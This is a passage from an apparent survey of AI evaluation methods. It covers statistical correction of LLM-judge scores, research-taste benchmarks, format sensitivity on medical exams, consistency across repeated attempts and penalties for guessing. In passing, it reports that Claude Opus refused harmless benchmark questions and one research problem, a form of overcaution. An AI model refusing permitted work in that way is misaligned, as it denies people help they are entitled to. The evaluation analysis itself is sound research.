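They then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide. A win rate can only lie between 0 and 100%, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals barely narrow it down.

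PPI++ may not have gained much from the judges in that test either. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the calibration sets had only 41 to 49 votes. By the usual formula, a 90% interval from that many votes alone is at most 26 points wide. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that PPI++ is essentially never worse than using the labels alone, but their guarantee is for large samples.

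### How good the judge has to be

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses a judge's value as the number of expert labels it saves:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

N is the total number of answers and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example with the physicians, ρ² is about 0.39, so their 200 labels are equivalent to about 300. Having the judge mark more answers could never raise that number above about 330.

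Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and makes each label count for roughly one and a half. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. On the BFF-Bench finance questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer itself, its kappa without a reference answer was 0.16, so it was nearly useless as a judge by this standard.

Each model needs at least 15 labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30. Thirty is enough for the statistics to work, but in the running example it would leave a margin of about 14 points either way, which is too wide to separate most leading models.

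However many answers the experts mark, the team must choose them at random, because a set of interesting or convenient cases could misrepresent the judge's errors. The team also must not adjust the judge's prompt while looking at its mistakes on those answers, because the judge would then do better on the calibration set than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

### Why good agreement is not enough

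Researchers often report that their judge agrees well with people and then analyse its raw scores as if people had given them. Arawjo uses 860 essays by US students learning English to show what can go wrong. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics.

Six judge models marked the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's weighted kappa with the human raters was 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. But a standard test on the raw scores found a difference between topics that would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times. The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated those on another. After a PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with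 300 different samples of human labels, the corrected test found a false difference 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

If the four topics had been four language models, a publisher could have announced a winner when there was none. Higher agreement doesn't reliably prevent such errors. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges on rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because random errors in a poor judge's scores hide its bias, while a consistent judge repeats the same bias on every answer. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa did reduce false findings, but the rate was still about 37% in one case with a kappa of 0.81.

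### When the calibration answers are different

PPI++ assumes that the calibration answers and the test answers come from the same source. Suppose the only expert labels are for an older, harder set of questions. The model was 40% accurate on that set, and its true accuracy on the new test is 60%. If the judge's error rates are the same on both sets, the judge passes 54% of the old answers and 66% of the new ones. With λ at about 0.5, the PPI++ estimate is 40 + 0.5 × 12, or 46%, which is 14 points too low. Rogan–Gladen takes only the judge's error rates from the old set, so it still gives 60%.

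Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations. They held accuracy at 50% on the test and varied it from 25% to 75% on the calibration set. Of the five methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

The correction still works if the test set has a different mix of correct and incorrect answers from the calibration set, but not if it has different kinds of mistakes. If the incorrect answers in the calibration set contain obvious errors and those in the test set contain subtle ones, the judge's specificity will be lower on the test set and the correction will be wrong. This could easily happen on HealthBench, where Gemma's error rates on the general criteria that physicians checked may not apply to the full score.

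Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and then combining the corrected scores. This requires enough labels in every group.

PPI++ is a better choice than Rogan–Gladen when experts can mark a random sample of the model's answers to the actual test. If the judge is weak, though, the average of the experts' marks on that sample is simpler and about as precise. Rogan–Gladen is worth considering when the expert labels have to come from a different set of answers and there is good reason to think the judge errs at the same rates on both sets.

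### One calibration for two models

A benchmark with 24 models would need 4,800 expert labels to give each model its own calibration set of 200. At the speed JudgmentBench's lawyers worked when using a rubric, that would take about 380 hours. A shortcut is to measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them for every other model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against this because a judge can make different errors on different models' answers. Suppose model A is 60% accurate, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on model A's answers. Model B is 65% accurate, but the judge spots model B's mistakes more easily, with a specificity of 0.9.

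| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Judge's raw score | 66% | 62% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 53% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 65% |

The raw scores wrongly put the better model, B, 4 points behind, and the correction widens the gap to 7. B loses because the judge marks its answers more accurately than the other model's. The correction assumes that the judge passed 30% of B's bad answers, so it subtracts points that B never received.

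The general formula for the error in B's corrected score is:

bias = [θ × (J_B − J_A) − (q₀_B − q₀_A)] / J_A

When the judge is poor, dividing by J_A magnifies any difference between the models. Self-preference is one source of such differences, because a judge that is lenient towards answers from its own model family has a lower specificity on them.

Fiedler found a real case in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered its multiple-choice questions, and the judges saw their reasoning with the final letter removed. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate, at 76.6% against 71.8%. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

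| Method | Gemma 3's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Correcting Gemma 3's score with Qwen's error rates lowered it from a raw 70% to 24%. Some of the judge's apparent errors may have been fair, because a model can pick the right letter after poor reasoning. But the score was supposed to measure accuracy, and a reader would have concluded with great confidence that Gemma 3, the better model, was much worse.

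PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the lead, and its interval just misses the true value. When the judge is this poor, the method relies mostly on the expert labels, so the calibration questions probably happened to favour Gemma 3. PPI++ also needs labelled answers from each model. Fiedler proves that if one model's calibration set is used for another, the only weight that keeps the estimate unbiased is λ = 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen.

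### Using J as a warning

Fiedler recommends checking whether J is reasonably high for each model, and whether it differs between them, before trusting a corrected comparison. The biology comparison would have failed both checks, because J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference was well away from zero.

Passing the checks does not guarantee an accurate correction. On the maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, with a true gap of 0.3 points, and the difference in J was within its margin of error. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still made Gemma 3 appear significantly worse, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. On the law questions, Mistral Large had a J of only 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other, but its raw scores gave almost exactly the true gap because it happened to overrate both models by about the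 same amount.

The second check also needs many labels. Suppose the judge's specificity on model B were 0.8 instead of 0.9. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from each model, the difference in J would be 0.10 with a margin of about 0.15, so the check would not detect the difference. Yet B's corrected score would be 59%, still below A's 60%.

Measuring J for both models requires expert labels for both, and a team with those labels can calibrate each model separately. Sharing one calibration across models saves work only if the judge proves stable over several models and the team then trusts it on the next one. If that model writes in a different style, J could change without anyone noticing.

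### What to report

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for reporting judged scores. Between them, they ask for:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings
- the correction method, or a statement that the scores are raw
- the number of expert labels, how the team chose the answers, and whether each model had its own calibration set
- the corrected score with its interval, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers
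- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J when comparing models
- who the experts were, how far they agreed, and how the team combined their verdicts.

For the physicians' example, the main result might read: "The judge passed 66% of 1,000 answers. After correction with PPI++, using 200 randomly chosen answers that physicians marked, the score is 59%, plus or minus 5.6 points. The judge's sensitivity on these answers was 0.90 and its specificity 0.71." This would fit in a leaderboard's notes, and a law firm or hospital could see from it that a rival model at 62% might not be better.

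If the diagnostics are bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim. Trying several corrections and choosing the most favourable result would defeat the purpose.

### When the experts' labels are uncertain

All of these methods treat the experts' verdicts as correct. They estimate the score the experts would have given if they had marked every answer, so if the experts are wrong, the corrected score will be wrong too.

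Experts who mislabel one answer in ten at random are like a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and a J of 0.8. Even with unlimited labels, a model that is truly 60% accurate would get a corrected score of 58%, and one that is 90% accurate would get 82%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 24. The margin of error wouldn't show this, because it covers only the chance variation in which answers the experts marked.

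Real disagreement, like that among HealthBench's physicians, is harder to correct for because there may be no true score. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on summaries of code and notes on code changes, found that when human raters disagree, pooling their labels often makes judges appear to match or surpass them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that the usual practice of checking judges against a single label per answer can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

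Lee and colleagues assume that experts either agree or have a fixed way of settling disputes. They suggest that when experts differ systematically, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements instead of one accuracy figure. A simple step in that direction would be to run the correction separately with each expert's labels. If the corrected score is 52% with a strict physician's labels and 64% with a lenient one's, a margin of 5.6 points around the average understates the uncertainty, and the two scores should be reported side by side.

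## Testing judgement where there is no answer key

Correcting a judge model's errors helps little on questions where good experts can disagree without any of them being wrong, such as whether to accept a settlement offer or which experiment to run first.

Benchmark designers have assessed models' answers to questions with no answer key in three ways. They have compared the model's choice with experts' choices, had someone act on the choice and measured the result, or waited and compared it with what happened later, such as which papers other researchers went on to cite. Research is the best field for comparing these standards because designers have used all three there. Researchers call this kind of judgement "research taste", meaning a sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out.

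### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was why defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use, and what research would help. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, four to each proposal. They gave scores from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing the proposal with another rater.

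Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a colleague shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement with researchers outside the conversation, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose clearly, to 68%, only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and still reported strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of 166. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate how well a human would do, they compared the labels with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the labeller, and found 77% agreement. Because the filter kept only clear cases, this figure doesn't measure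 how often safety researchers agree about research in general.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. None of the others was distinguishable from guessing.

### How much 92 pairs can show

The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n pairs is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 60% on 92 pairs this gives 10 points, so Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

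| | Pairs | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all pairs | 92 | 60% | ±10 |
| Fable 5, proposals answering different questions | 74 | 69% | ±11 |
| Researchers, main estimate | 85 | 77% | ±9 |
| Researchers, where one other person had scored both proposals | 50 | 83% | ±10 |

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is probably real. It is less certain that Fable 5 does better than chance. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best score would be about 60% on average. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence of real ability. The margins of error are also too narrow, because the same proposal can appear in as many as ten pairs, and a model that misjudges it can get them all wrong.

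The lowest score that Baig and colleagues report is about 41%, which is still compatible with guessing. A model with no research taste should get about half the pairs right, and only a score below roughly 40% would be good evidence that a model tends to pick what the experts reject.

Something like that may have happened to Fable 5 on part of the test. If its 60% and 69% come from the same settings, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but on these pairs the models often gave the question as their reason anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. So some of the failure comes from following the wrong instruction, which is easier to fix than poor taste.

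A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each, which is quick for a decision that might occupy someone for months.

Scoring a model by its agreement with raters also rewards it for learning their habits. Baig and colleagues gave some models examples of earlier preferences, and those models' explanations often relied on which techniques particular researchers liked. This could raise a model's score without improving its judgement of any other proposal.

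Recordings of the discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. The most common reason, in 23% of cases, was that they expected different results, for example because they disagreed about whether a technique would work in new situations. Running the experiment could settle those disagreements. In 21% of cases they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment can resolve, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

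### The results of acting on a choice

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did run the experiments for *TasteVal*, a benchmark of eight machine-learning problems. They keep these problems secret but have published a similar example. The task is to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text as well as possible. Mandarin has 1.47 billion tokens available and Zulu has 12 million, but both count equally towards the score, so whoever makes the selection has to decide how much Zulu to repeat and how much Mandarin to discard.

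The model under test describes an experiment in words but writes no code. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on a single chip and reports back. The model reads the report and designs the next experiment, continuing until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work on the problems through the same agent, and paid them to read up on the subject first. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt at each became the standard.

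The score is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a result / chip time the model needed to reach it

A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were few problems (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one) and multipliers often differed enormously between them. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

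The multiplier measures speed, so once a model has passed the expert's best result, getting further ahead doesn't directly raise it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also measured the quality of the final result. That quality has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, whereas the multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025.

These scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of an experiment. If an idea works, the model gets credit even if every expert thinks the idea is silly. Anthropic tests automated safety researchers on benchmarks for a related reason, which is that people with flawed judgement could miss the automated researchers' errors in work that is harder to check.

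This approach requires problems with a reliable measure of success, which much real research lacks. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. No expert attempted the harder version, so we can't tell whether hiding the scoring method would have hurt people's performance as much.

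### Why a model can fail TASTE and do well on TasteVal

Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, but it did about as well as the best expert on the normal form of those four TasteVal problems. The results are compatible because the two benchmarks test different things.

Most pairs in TASTE contain proposals on different questions, so the rater has to decide which question matters more. TasteVal fixes the question in advance, and Jaffe and Sherburn say that it doesn't measure the choice of problems. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar division in political economy. On their benchmark, SnyderBench, the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

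TasteVal also lets a model learn from its mistakes. A model that can't tell which of two experiments is better can run both and keep the better result. In TASTE there is one verdict and no feedback. A run on TasteVal can last five days, and the model can think for any length of time between experiments without using chip time.

The experts may also be wrong. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes earlier research in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. If experts' advance opinions predict results poorly, a model could disagree with the experts and still choose well. TASTE can't detect this because nobody carried out its 50 proposals.

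TasteVal doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is a better scientist than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most tuned or combined known methods. The experts did the same, and their submissions included nothing wholly new. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. This difference would matter more on problems with noisier scores.

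### Running the rejected experiments too

The outcome of one choice usually doesn't show what a different choice would have led to. Kanke avoided this problem by running every experiment the models proposed, including those they ranked last.

Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments when working alone and five when working as a team of several copies. It set a threshold that each result had to pass, estimated the probability that it would, and ranked the five experiments in each set. Another agent then had up to 45 minutes on one chip to run each experiment, and 412 of the 415 proposals produced a result. Three language models audited the work.

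The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. On one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models listed the same check first.

The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. The experiment they ranked first was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the model had written first. Perhaps models tend to write their best idea first, in which case ranking adds little. Seven papers are also too few to rule out a modest benefit from ranking.

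The weak point is the auditors. Running an experiment shows what happened, but the auditors still have to decide whether the result was worth having. They were a panel of judge models, two of which had also proposed experiments, and the main results don't depend on any human expert's verdict. Outcomes can completely replace expert opinion only when everyone accepts the measure of success, as on TasteVal.

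### Forecasts

Forecasts are easier to mark because the outcome eventually becomes known. Jaffe and Sherburn turned 1,173 experiments from TasteVal into a forecasting benchmark. The model reads a description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and predicts the new score. The benchmark divides the model's error by the average change between earlier scores. If earlier scores changed by two points on average and the prediction is off by one point, the resulting error is 0.5.

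Always predicting the best score so far gives an average error of 0.56, and repeating the latest score gives 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.21, because results vary slightly when the same experiment is repeated. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this limit by running 24 experiments nine times each. On their fitted trend, models have closed about half the gap between repeating the latest score and this limit, which puts their error near 0.41. That is clearly better than either simple rule, but the comparison doesn't include human forecasters.

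In rTaste, the models' forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the written plans. The original model had searched the literature and could read the code, but apparently neither improved its forecasts.

A forecast can be scored only after someone defines the event it predicts, and that definition can affect the score more than the science does. Four of Kanke's runs tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All four results supported the idea, but the fourth would be counted as a failure because it missed its threshold of 8 percentage points. The other three passed with a threshold of 5. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests, and their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude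 Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the higher pass rate does not show that the Claude models' ideas were better.

### Later outcomes, or conformity?

Most research takes too long to carry out as part of a benchmark. A benchmark can instead compare a model's judgements with what other scientists later did, but this may reward the model for following fashion.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature on four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote over 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. A language model summarised each paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A judge model then looked for matches, and rarer kinds of match counted for more.

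The agents reached about 26% of the human level on the sources they cited and 18% on ideas, where the human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another. For ideas, that level is only 11% to 14%, depending on the area, so the agents' proposals covered roughly 2% of the ideas in the human papers. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than their concrete approaches.

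Using a whole community as the standard has some merit, because researchers spend months or years on the projects they choose, which shows more commitment than a rating given after six minutes. But funding, fashion and news also influence their choices. Someone writing in mid-2026 had seen six months of papers that the agents could not search.

Zhong and colleagues tested the conformity objection directly by having experts review proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The proposals that no human paper resembled did worst, which suggests that they were weaker ideas and not opportunities that everyone had missed. This is a sensible check, but it again relies on expert opinion. Reviewers from the same fields may share the fashions that shaped the 2026 papers, and they would be most likely to underrate a really unusual idea. Running a sample of the unmatched proposals, as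 Kanke did, would be more convincing.

The scores are another reason for caution. In one setting on machine-learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored 6.0% on ideas, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both scored 2.3%. This may be because vaguer proposals are easier to match, which seems at least as likely as Llama 4 Scout having better research taste than the two newer models.

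Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, are much more exposed to the objection. Their benchmark asks models to judge the value of 300 existing papers from six fields, including medicine and finance. The right answer for each paper is an index from 0 to 100, calculated mostly from publication records:

| Part of the index | Weight |
|---|---|
| Citations | 29.5% |
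| Prestige of the journal | 15.3% |
| New combinations of concepts | 12.9% |
| Breadth of references | 11.8% |
| Difference in meaning from earlier work | 11.6% |
| Size and international spread of the team | 10.1% |
| Disruption of earlier literature | 8.9% |

Citations and journal prestige make up almost 45% of the total weight. Gao and colleagues set each of the other weights by how well that part predicted citations and prestige, so novelty counts only to the extent that it went with being cited or getting into a good journal. They used data from 998 quantum physics papers to set the weights, then applied the same weights to medicine and finance. The weight for citations comes from a statistical model that explained only 17% of the variation in journal prestige.

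A 1998 paper in the set, about cooling magnetically trapped atoms, scores 79 for disruption, 14 for its team, and 46 overall. With the same physics and the highest possible team score, it would score 55 overall.

Models generally did better on this benchmark when they could look papers up in bibliographic databases, as one would expect of a test that largely measures reputation. The benchmark could be useful for predicting a paper's standing, but a model would lose points for recognising an excellent paper that everyone had ignored.

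*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier scored models on predicting how fast papers gather citations. The models did badly, but Mahajan and colleagues suspected that citations were a flawed measure of taste.

### Noticing problems nobody assigned

Professional judgement often means raising something the client didn't ask about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this in its tax edition, which has 50 assignments and 1,789 files. In one assignment, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax.

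Under US rules, she can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify. But from about the end of August 2027, the five-year period will no longer include two years of living there, so she could lose the whole exclusion if the sale is delayed. OpenAI's Astra assessed both dates correctly but never mentioned the deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it every time.

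Astra could clearly apply the rule, since it had done so twice. But it didn't account for delays in property sales, or for the possibility that Anna didn't know what a delay would cost. It would still have got full marks on an accuracy test with one question about each date.

In other assignments, the agent has to find the problem in the files. In one, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, where it may owe tax. The agent has a median of 30 files to read per assignment, and nobody tells it which ones matter.

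Surge AI scores this kind of judgement by expert agreement, in a form that is easier to apply than TASTE's. Tax professionals decide beforehand which problems a good adviser would raise and put them in a rubric, and three layers of expert review follow. As on ProfBench, the grader then only has to check the answer against the rubric. The disadvantage is that an agent would get no credit for finding a real problem that the rubric's writers had missed.

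An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of the time, while Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of the time and Opus 5.5 passed 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at every assignment, as in Anna's case, those rates are 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, and the differences are too small to rank the models.

An agent can also have a low pass rate while getting most of the work right. With 20 criteria, a 95% threshold allows one miss, so an agent that met each criterion 82% of the time, independently, would pass only about one attempt in ten. A strict threshold is reasonable for a tax return, which a client can't file if a fifth of it is wrong. But the pass rate combines missed deadlines with arithmetic errors and missing paperwork, so two agents with the same rate could differ greatly in how often they notice problems they weren't asked to look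 for. To measure that, Surge AI would need to report results on the criteria for those problems separately.

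## How test conditions, repetition and age change a score

Meditron3-70B, an open medical model, averaged 16.8% on Polish medical exams with an older set of instructions and 55.8% on the same questions with a new one. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, found that the older instructions contained a sample answer to show the format, and that models tended to choose the letter in the sample. The new instructions left it out, and where possible the software restricted models to valid answers. Always repeating one of five letters would still score about 20%, so some of Meditron's earlier replies probably couldn't be read as answers.

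The best model in the study, Qwen3.5-122B, scored about 75% in both cases. But the Polish model PLLuM-70B rose from 39.4% to 57.1% and overtook Bielik-11B, which stayed near 55%.

### Wording and format

Lasik and colleagues then changed the questions themselves. Their benchmark has 38,431 multiple-choice questions from exams for physicians, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. They altered 68% of them, each in one of four ways:

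- Some questions list several statements and offer combinations of them as options, such as "1 and 3". The altered version drops the combinations, and the model has to name every correct statement.
- Others include an option such as "answers C and D are correct". The altered version removes it, and the model has to select both C and D.
- In a third group, "None of the answers is correct" replaces the correct option.
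- Questions that make sense without options became open-ended, with a judge model marking the answers.

On the first three kinds, scores fell steeply:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.1% | 22.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 60.8% | 14.1% |
| Meditron3-70B | 56.4% | 25.9% |
| MediPhi | 37.8% | 31.9% |

Lucky guesses explain little of this drop. If Qwen could answer 71.6% of the questions without guessing and guessed among five options on the rest, it would score 77.3%, so removing the guesses would account for less than 6 of the 30 points it lost. Elimination probably explains more, because a model that identifies statement 2 as false can rule out every option containing it without judging the other statements.

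The altered questions are also harder. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time will get all five right only 59% of the time, and a physician's score would fall for the same reason. So neither 77% nor 47% is Qwen's "true" medical competence.

In the third alteration, "None of the answers is correct" is always the right choice, so a model that always picks it gets full marks. MediPhi tended to pick this option on the Polish-language exams, where the alterations raised its average score by 3.8 points. Mixing in questions where "None" is wrong would fix the problem.

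Qwen averaged 63.1% on the open-ended questions, as marked by the judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To check the judge, Lasik and colleagues had medical experts mark answers from four other models. On 743 answers, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.649. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.921, on a smaller shared set and after the researchers removed one outlier. The judge passed 270 of the 743 answers and the experts passed 220. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 0.85 and a specificity of about 0.84, so the judge passed roughly one in six of the answers that the experts failed.

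A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements between the experts and the judge model. The experts had often marked an answer down for a nonexistent medical term or an error in unrequested detail. The judge model gave more weight to how closely the answer resembled the reference.

The study didn't include the leading commercial models, which may lose less when the format changes.

### Getting it right every time

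*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model is right on every attempt, whereas most benchmarks report how often it is right on a single attempt. The Google benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task.

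The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 86% of question families.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ. For p = 0.97, the chance of 16 successes in a row is 61%, well below the 86% that Kelly and colleagues found. Their figure is higher because the errors were concentrated on certain questions, which made 16 attempts about as likely to include a failure as five independent ones (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

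GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example of a model repeating its errors. Nearly all of its mistakes were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and 97.5% correctly on all four attempts, whereas independent errors would have reduced the second figure to 91.5%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model always failed and half from variation between attempts.

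Failures cluster mostly within single questions, not families. Gemini 4 Carbon got 93.8% of questions right four times in a row. It passed 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures were independent across the versions in a family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while few failed the other three. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, so a model can misread one arrangement of objects and correctly read a nearly identical picture.

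Users need to handle random errors and consistent errors differently. Asking about warfarin and ibuprofen five times and comparing the replies would probably expose a model that is wrong at random one time in five, but not one that gives the same wrong answer every time.

Counting only perfect records also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on whole families. About 4 points of the larger gap came from Opus refusing harmless questions, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures.

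The benchmark is a poor guide to how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because its designers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody asked people to answer all four versions of each question four times. Without tools, people got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt.

### Guessing

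Most benchmarks give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, designed for Artificial Analysis, that penalises wrong answers.

It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and business. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. The model has no search tools, and its instructions say to answer only if it is confident. The benchmark reports two unusual measures:

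index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not answered)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or 49% of all questions.

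Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and no answer earns 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)c points from answering. This is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so guessing always raises the expected score. With c = 1, as in the index, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% with c = 3 and 90% with c = 9.

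The size of the penalty can change which model looks best. The table applies three penalties to the launch results, using percentages of incorrect answers worked out from the published rates and scores:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 39 | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 36 | 5 | −58 |
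| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 16 | −6 | −50 |

On plain accuracy, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tie for first. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, Opus 4.1 leads. With a penalty of 3, the small Haiku 4.5 leads, even though it answers fewer than half as many questions correctly as Opus 4.1. The models might have answered fewer questions if the instructions had announced the higher penalty. A model that never answered would score 0, which is higher than all four models' scores with a penalty of 3 and would have placed fourth of 36 on the real index.

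These models are old now, but the choice of penalty is still open. With a penalty of 1, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. That may suit a lawyer who checks every citation, but it is far too low for a patient deciding whether to take ibuprofen with warfarin, who loses little by hearing "ask your pharmacist".

### Harness and settings

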